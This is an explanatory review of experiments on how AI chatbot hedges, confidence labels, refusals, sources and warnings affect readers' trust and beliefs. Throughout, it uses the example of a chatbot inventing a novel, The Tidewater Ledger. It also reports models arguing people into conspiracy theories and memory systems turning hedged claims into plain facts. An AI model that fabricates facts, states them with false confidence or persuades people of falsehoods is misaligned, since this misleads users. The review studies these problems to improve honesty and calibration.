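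Players relied less on moderate phrases such as "I believe it's" when the agent's other answers were usually very sure than when they were usually unsure. This is reasonable, since "I believe" expresses less confidence than usual for the first agent and more than usual for the second. It also means that a fixed table from phrases to probabilities, like Sherman Kent's, cannot predict how much people will rely on a phrase.

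Players also relied about 10% more on answers to questions that involved calculation, although the agent expressed the same confidence. A friendly opening such as "I'm happy to help!" raised perceived warmth by 33% on average but reliance by less than 2%. Reliance differed by 30% between players depending on how competent they thought the friendly agent was, but this correlation doesn't establish that perceived competence caused the difference.

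### What readers learn from feedback

People might learn how reliable a particular model's hedges are. To test this, Zhou and colleagues ran three interactive versions of the original game, each with 25 new players. Players now saw Marvin's whole answer and learned after each of 50 questions whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing.

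In the first version, Marvin always hedged wrong answers and stated right ones confidently. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Over all 50 rounds, they chose correctly 97% of the time.

The other two versions included five misleading answers among the first 20 questions, after which the wording was reliable again.

| Marvin's misleading answers | Correct choices while some answers misled | Correct choices afterwards |
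|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers that sounded sure | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered from needless hedges but not from confident errors. After confident errors, they relied on 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% in the original game, even though every hedged answer was wrong. Frequent confident errors may therefore make people less likely to heed a model's hedges. However, the groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of players to remove people who were not trying. This probably also removed some who found the wording confusing.

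A reader who adds *The Tidewater Ledger* to a list may never find out that it doesn't exist. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people who learned after each conversation whether the assistant had been right with people who did not. Reliance on helpful and unhelpful assistants diverged over the experiment among people who got feedback, but did not change systematically among those who didn't. People without feedback rated the helpful assistant as somewhat more reliable than the unhelpful one (4.5 against 3.9), but the difference was not significant. Marvin's players may have learned to read his hedges only because the game repeatedly showed them the answers.

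### Labels and percentages beside the answer

A chatbot can also show confidence outside its prose. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this, with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. For example, the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

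Some people saw the answer alone. Others saw it with a high or low confidence label, the same label in a larger bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or the icons and a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt. Everyone rated the answer and the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

The confidence signals had a real but small effect on the first ratings. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers with a high-confidence signal averaged 3.77 and those with a low-confidence signal averaged 3.62. The average ratings of right and wrong answers also differed by 0.15 points. The signal had about the same effect on both, so a high-confidence signal made a wrong dose look more accurate, just as it did a right one. A low-confidence signal on a wrong answer lowered its rating by only about 0.15 points, leaving it well above the middle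 of the scale.

The type of indicator mattered little. Before they knew whether an answer was correct, people trusted the chatbot slightly more with a text label or source icons than with a percentage (*d* = 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations). Many ratings did not differ from those for an answer with no indicator. People were also warier of the medical answers, with or without an indicator.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer significantly affected their trust, while correctness had a very large effect (*d* = 1.94). Critics of hedging can fairly say that a label does not protect a chatbot's reputation after an error. But a warning is meant to help people before they know the truth, and outside an experiment readers are seldom told whether the answer was right.

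Warren and colleagues recommend erring towards low confidence because confident errors reduce trust more than hesitant right answers do. This comparison is weak support because the answers also differ in whether they were right. Comparing confident errors with hesitant errors would be fairer, and the relevant statistical interaction was tiny. Participants also rated only a single screenshot and did not have to decide whether to take the drug.

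The researchers' interviews with eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, suggest one reason why the labels had so little effect. Some users took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but taking high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked would make a label dangerous, because users would skip the check it was supposed to guide.

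### When the model declines

Abstention avoids misread hedges, but people dislike it. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. Depending on the group, the AI system declined to answer none, two or four of the questions. Half of the answers it gave were true, and half were false answers that the researchers had prepared.

Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. True answers scored highest, false answers scored about 0.75 points lower, and refusals scored far below both, with unexplained refusals averaging about 1.2. Participants preferred false answers to no answer even though they rated them 0.82 points less accurate than true ones.

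Explaining a refusal, for example with "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information", raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system declined twice. The gain was not statistically significant when it declined four times. Unexplained refusals were equally unpopular at both frequencies. People may therefore tire of explanations faster than of refusals themselves, although the test was short, with only 18 questions.

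Nahar and colleagues also found that declining some questions did not make a system's other answers seem more accurate. They suggest that people did not take refusals as a sign of caution. But the refusals in this experiment did not reflect caution, because they replaced true and false answers in equal numbers. The remaining answers were still half false in every group, so participants were right not to rate them as more accurate. If a system declined mainly the questions it would have got wrong, people might over time come to see its other answers as more accurate.

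No group saw hedged answers, so the experiment does not show whether people would be more satisfied with an answer containing "may" than with a refusal. It also measured satisfaction in a setting where participants lost nothing by accepting a false answer. The result still matters for training, because if raters score replies by satisfaction, they will reward a confident fabrication over an honest refusal, much as they already penalise hedges.

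People also become less willing to admit ignorance when they can consult an AI system. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered six difficult questions about films. Having the option to ask an AI tool nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, both among 314 people who could query a live system and among 310 people for whom every available AI response was wrong. Guessing was reasonable because a wrong answer left these participants no worse off than withholding one. Still, the effect suggests that a hedge may not leave readers undecided, because they may prefer to use an answer once they have one.

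### Fluent and friendly errors

Other features of an answer's style can have the opposite effect on readers from a hedge. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study by its communication scientists in which people rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Since the two systems differed in both style and accuracy, the equal ratings suggest that eloquence made up for the errors. It is unclear from these ratings whether a hedge would have cancelled the advantage of eloquence.

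*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment on conversational style by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you*, 477 people used a fake health assistant that gave them false information, including a claim that ginger could outperform chemotherapy. One version made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies gradually, while the other gave instant, impersonal replies. People trusted the conversational version more, even when its claims were absurd.

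Liao and Sundar's explanation is that people habitually assume machines lack human intuition and judgment, and that conversation suppresses this assumption. In *REL-A.I.*, greetings affected perceived warmth much more than reliance, so higher trust in the health assistant need not mean that many more people would have acted on its advice. Both results still complicate the case for hedges, because a hedge can come with a friendly tone that may reduce the reader's suspicion, as in "I may be mistaken, but I'm glad you asked!"

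### Whether sources work better

People say they prefer evidence to statements of confidence. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time, mostly by looking for information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or reading what other people had said. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence in medical advice, so users who rarely ask for a confidence rating may still want a warning.

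Interviewees admitted that they might not open source links when in a rush, and several had followed links to pages that did not exist. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the mere presence of sources made answers seem more credible. People who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the system, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

The health assistant experiment had a similar result. A button for verifying a claim had almost no effect by itself. Trust fell substantially among people who used the button and saw the evidence, but only half used it when they were free to choose. People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the button might help the other half less.

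Any source cited for *The Tidewater Ledger* would have to be invented or irrelevant, and a reader who opened it would probably notice. A reader who saw the citation but didn't open it could end up more confident in the book than if the model had said "may". Sources and hedges could therefore work together, with readers using the hedges to decide which sources to open.

It is uncertain whether hedges prompt people to check an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marks of uncertainty on single words, on relations within an answer and on the whole answer. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more often, and the paper concludes that such marks can raise acceptance without helping people spot errors. Marks on relations reduced link clicks and web searches, and people reported relying more on the AI, including on its uncertainty information. These results suggest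 a risk in highlighting the doubtful steps in an answer, as the design by Wu and colleagues does, because readers may assume that someone has checked the rest.

### Hedges in real conversations

Biswas and Lin looked for the same behaviour outside the laboratory. They took 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message from two public collections of conversations. Most of the pairs dated from 2023 to 2025. A language model classified whether the user accepted the answer, asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed it. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the 368,644 pairs where they responded to a checkable claim or recommendation.

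Users asked for support and disputed answers more often when the wording was uncertain. Uncertain wording was the only one of eleven answer features tied more closely to asking for support than to disputing, and the difference was small. The difference was clearest in requests for technical help, where a user who reads "this might be a driver problem" can ask how to find out. In requests for information, refusals were tied more closely to disputes.

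These results are consistent with the view that hedges prompt users to check claims, but a difficult question can cause both the hedge and the user's doubts. The records also don't include searches users made in another tab. Biswas and Lin note that users often ask for confirmation from the same system that made the claim. If a user asks "Are you sure?" about *The Tidewater Ledger*, the same model replies with no more evidence than before.

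About 32% of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or another authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved records may omit some links that users saw on screen, but the gap is large enough to suggest that users often get answers that appeal to evidence without providing it. Some critics want sources in place of hedges, but chatbots in these records seldom visibly provided sources.

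The records cannot be used to test whether people grow tired of hedges, because they track conversations, which average five exchanges, rather than individual users. The experiments were also short. A typical participant spent about 17 minutes on the refusals study and six and a half on the factuality indicators, and each of Marvin's games with feedback lasted 50 questions. None of this work followed the same readers for weeks, which would be long enough for them to stop noticing the word "may" or learn to act on it.

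## Whether hedged claims still persuade

A reader who sees that Ortvik "may also have written" *The Tidewater Ledger* might decide not to look for it but still become slightly more confident that she wrote a second novel. Experiments that record only whether people act on an answer miss this change in belief. To detect it, researchers have to ask people how strongly they believe the claim before and after reading the answer.

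### Belief before and after an AI answer

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured how AI-generated responses changed the beliefs of 304 American adults, who each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. For every item, participants set a slider between 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) and 100%, read a response, and set the slider again. They could not choose the midpoint. The responses were either brief, with one source and one key fact, or detailed, with at least two sources, facts and statistics. The paper classed their wording as low confidence if it was hedged ("might", "I'm not sure"), medium if it was plain, with no hedges, and high if it was emphatic ("undoubtedly", "I am confident").

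The main measure was how far belief moved towards the AI's position:

$$\text{shift} = a\,(x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}})$$

Here *x* is the slider setting, and *a* is 1 if the response supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. The researchers also counted a switch whenever someone crossed the midpoint. A person who went from 40% to 65% on a claim the AI supported would have a shift of 25 and be counted as switching.

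| | Hedged | Plain | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the AI's position | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Coefficient for shift, relative to hedged | | 5.84 | 3.42 |
| Coefficient for switching, relative to hedged | | 0.76 | not significant |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Misread the AI's position | 10.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |

The last two rows follow from the counts in the paper. The paper's text gives 45.1% for emphatic answers that moved people away, but this must be a misprint.

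Hedged answers still moved people about two-thirds as far as plain ones. Adding detail to a hedged answer increased the shift by 3.72 points and multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4 (a coefficient of 0.87). These figures apply only to hedged answers because the regression uses a brief, hedged answer as its baseline and lets detail and wording interact. If a model hedges a claim about a novel it has invented, the details it includes may therefore offset much of the hedge's effect.

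Emphatic answers did slightly worse than plain ones, perhaps partly because of how the emphasis was worded. Another study found, as its title says, that *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"*.

People moved away from the AI's position more often after hedged answers than after plain ones. Most of the extra moves probably came from people who understood the answer and took the hedge as a reason to doubt it. Wu and colleagues link moves away to misreading, and people who misread the AI's position moved away from it 75% of the time, compared with 13% for everyone else. But misreading was only slightly more common with hedged answers, and the difference was not significant. Hedged answers produced 124 more moves away than plain answers but only 28 more misreadings, which would account for about 17 of the extra moves.

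The AI's factual answers were always correct, so the experiment does not measure whether people believe hedged errors. Every hedged answer also cited at least one source. One answer said "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro" about the 2016 Olympics and then cited *Encyclopedia Britannica*. Some people may have trusted the encyclopedia and ignored the hedge, which they could not have done with an answer without a source.

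### Vague wording in false claims

The closest test with false claims used human-written rumours. Li and Fu (2026), in *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, showed 182 Chinese university students five short passages that fact-checkers had debunked. Each original cited a specific source and an exact number. Some students saw versions with a vague source ("some experts"), a vague number ("several") or both.

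| Source | Number | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Exact | 55.1% |
| Specific | Vague | 67.4% |
| Vague | Exact | 73.7% |
| Vague | Vague | 77.1% |

Vagueness made the students more suspicious, and a vague source did so more than a vague number. Even so, they accepted the vaguest versions nearly a quarter of the time. The students were probably warier than people are in ordinary reading, because they had to label each passage true or false right after reading it. The experiment also included no true passages, so the students may have become more suspicious of everything vague without getting better at spotting falsehoods.

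These passages were vague about evidence and contained no words such as "probably". The sentence about Ortvik instead combines a tentative verb with a very specific title. If exact details make a false claim more believable, as they did in this study, the title may weaken the hedge's effect. Li and Fu also cite conflicting earlier results, including one study in which hedged language made news seem more credible and another in which it was associated with lower credibility.

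Research on innuendo gives more reason to doubt that hedges protect readers. The psychologist Daniel Wegner showed people headlines that made an accusation ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), posed it as a question, or denied it. According to *There was not, they did not*, a paper on how people remember negated statements, both the questions and the denials gave people a worse impression of Talbert than neutral headlines did, and may have been as damaging as the accusation. *The Future of Action Video Games in Psychological Research and Application*, which applies Wegner's work to headlines about gaming, adds that the effect was only slightly weaker when the source had a bad reputation.

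However, an impression of a person differs from a belief in a claim. Someone can feel uneasy about Talbert while thinking the Mafia story is probably false. The Ortvik sentence gives readers no similar reason for unease, so the innuendo results apply better to hedged accusations than to hedged book titles.

### What people believe two days later

A hedge could also lose its effect as the reader forgets it. Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019), in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, had people study statements with qualifiers attached, then asked them two days later to rate the truth of those statements and some new ones. People rated the statements they had seen before as more likely to be true, even when all the qualifiers had expressed doubt, such as "improbable" and "impossible".

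Three further studies suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers, so forgetting was not the whole explanation. *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely* suggests instead that a statement is easier to read the second time, and that people take this ease as a sign of truth. On this account, someone could remember that the chatbot had been unsure about *The Tidewater Ledger* and still find the title more believable because they had seen it before.

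The illusory truth effect is the general tendency to believe repeated statements. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias. Its results on qualifiers are more encouraging than those of Stanley and colleagues. Qualifiers that cast doubt on a statement reduced the effect by 0.57, enough to cancel it. But this estimate rests on only seven effect sizes, so it is still unclear whether doubtful wording protects people later.

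The meta-analysis also found that the later effect was 0.10 when people judged whether statements were true as they first read them, compared with 0.47 when they read passively. A hedge that makes a reader ask whether the book exists could therefore help even if the word itself has little effect, although Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to fade after about two days. In the same analysis, telling people after a delay that a statement was false reduced the effect by 1.12, about twice as much as a qualifier did.

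Most of this research used stronger qualifiers than chatbots do. "Improbable" means that a claim is likely to be false, while "may" leaves the question open and often suggests that the speaker has some reason to mention the claim. A chatbot's usual hedges should therefore be less effective than the qualifiers in these experiments at keeping readers from believing false claims.

Source labels may have even less effect. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, labelling statements as advertising or as scientific findings did not significantly change people's later judgments of their truth.

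### When an AI argues for something false

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured how much false arguments from an AI can change people's beliefs. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with a model instructed to argue for or against it.

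In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size was not significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects of 11.9 and 12.9 points. Large shifts were less common when the model argued the false side, with 7% of people moving 40 points or more towards the theory and 16% moving that far away from it. Many of the others who heard the case for the theory came to think that it might have some truth to it, a modest change that a hedged claim could also cause.

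None of the experiments varied hedging, but one tested a related remedy, telling the model to use only accurate arguments. This cut the share of false claims it made for the theories from 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. But accurate statements can still mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment, and even perfect hedging of false statements would not have prevented this.

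In a second conversation after the first experiment, an AI told people that the model had misled them and rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With the ordinary GPT-4o, it ended 3.2 points below the starting level. Belief could fall below its original level because the second conversation also gave people reasons to reject a theory they had initially been unsure about.

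These corrections addressed every false claim and came immediately, so they don't show how well a correction would work a week later. They also required someone to know which claims were false, and that is unlikely for a title as obscure as *The Tidewater Ledger*.

### Where the hedge disappears

Hedges affect which details people pass on. In *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012), people listened to spontaneous speech that contained precise quantities. When they retold the conversation to someone else, they were less likely to include hedged quantities than unhedged ones. When they answered questions alone, they remembered hedged details better than details marked with the filler word "like". They had therefore remembered the hedged information but seem to have considered it too unreliable to repeat.

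The results on sharing fit this caution. Vague wording had no direct effect on whether the students in Li and Fu's experiment said they would share a rumour. In the last conspiracy experiment, arguments from three of the four models raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but none significantly increased the proportion of people who said they would post in favour of the theory.

AI memory systems can keep a claim but drop its hedge. Assistants that remember earlier sessions often store short "facts" instead of the full conversation. A language model writes these facts from the useful parts of the conversation, and the software gives them to the model in a new session. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested where this process loses tentative wording.

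The hedge disappeared when the language model rewrote the conversation. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned a casual, tentative remark into a plain statement for all five phrasings that Kwon tried. Each of four rewriting models removed the hedge in at least four cases out of five. A store that kept the original sentences also kept the hedge, and converting a sentence into the numbers that the software uses for searching did not remove it.

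A third product, Zep, turned rumours into plain facts in 11 of 12 attempts, but never did so with claims marked "probably" in 12 attempts. A lost hedge is also hardest to notice in rumours, because the models that later read the memory often treated "reportedly" as a plain assertion but were much more careful with "probably".

Kwon reduced the problem by instructing the rewriting model to preserve how sure the speaker had been. Wrong decisions based on tentative remarks fell from 45% to 10%, and the assistant still acted on confident remarks. Because the scenarios were invented, we can identify the cause from these figures but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

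The remarks in Kwon's tests came from users, but a system that rewrites a whole conversation could also drop the chatbot's own hedges. The memory might then contain "Ortvik wrote *The Tidewater Ledger*", and in the next session the chatbot could state this as fact to the same person it had earlier told that Ortvik "may" have written it. Summaries also shorten text by rewriting it, and hedges are easy to cut. Kwon did not test summaries, however, and readers can at least check the wording when the original is beside the summary.

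### A hedge on one claim or a warning on all of them

A developer can warn users that anything the chatbot writes may be wrong, instead of hedging particular claims. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. People gave their views on a political topic, talked to a model instructed to change those views, and gave their views again. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that language models make honest mistakes, can have motives other than informing people, and may present information selectively.

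Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). The reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations didn't change people's views much to begin with. Telling people which side the model would argue for did not make the warning significantly more effective. Warnings also did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which should reassure developers who worry about driving users away.

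The familiar notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is a much weaker message. It doesn't suggest that the model may be trying to persuade anyone, and people see it so often that they may stop reading it. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues gives some reason to think that a warning's content matters. In it, general warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference to the illusory truth effect, whether people read them before first seeing the statements or before rating them. The political experiments did not compare a warning about mistakes with a warning about motives, so they don't show which part of the warning paragraph worked.

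A general warning also doesn't help readers decide which claims to doubt. Suppose a plain statement raises a reader's belief by 16 points, whether it is true or false. Suppose also that a warning halves every rise and a hedge cuts a rise by a third, roughly as in the experiments by Orchinik and Rand and by Wu and colleagues. The last row uses the hedging rates from Sadi and colleagues, which are 11% for right answers and 25% for wrong ones.

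| | Rise in belief, true claim | Rise in belief, false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No hedge or warning | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Warning about everything | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Hedges on false claims only | 16.0 | 10.7 |
| Hedges where models put them | 15.4 | 14.7 |

The figures come from different tasks, so the table is only a rough guide. The warning reduces belief in false claims the most, but it reduces belief in true claims just as much. Well-placed hedges don't reduce belief in true claims, but readers' belief in false claims still rises by more than 10 points. With hedges where models actually put them, readers end up believing true and false claims almost equally.

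Kwon found a similar difference between labels and wording when the reader was another model. Labeling a stored fact "unverified" often had little effect if the fact itself was stated plainly, while rewriting the fact in tentative language worked better. If people read the same way, a notice at the bottom of the screen will do little to offset a flat statement that *The Tidewater Ledger* is Ortvik's second novel.
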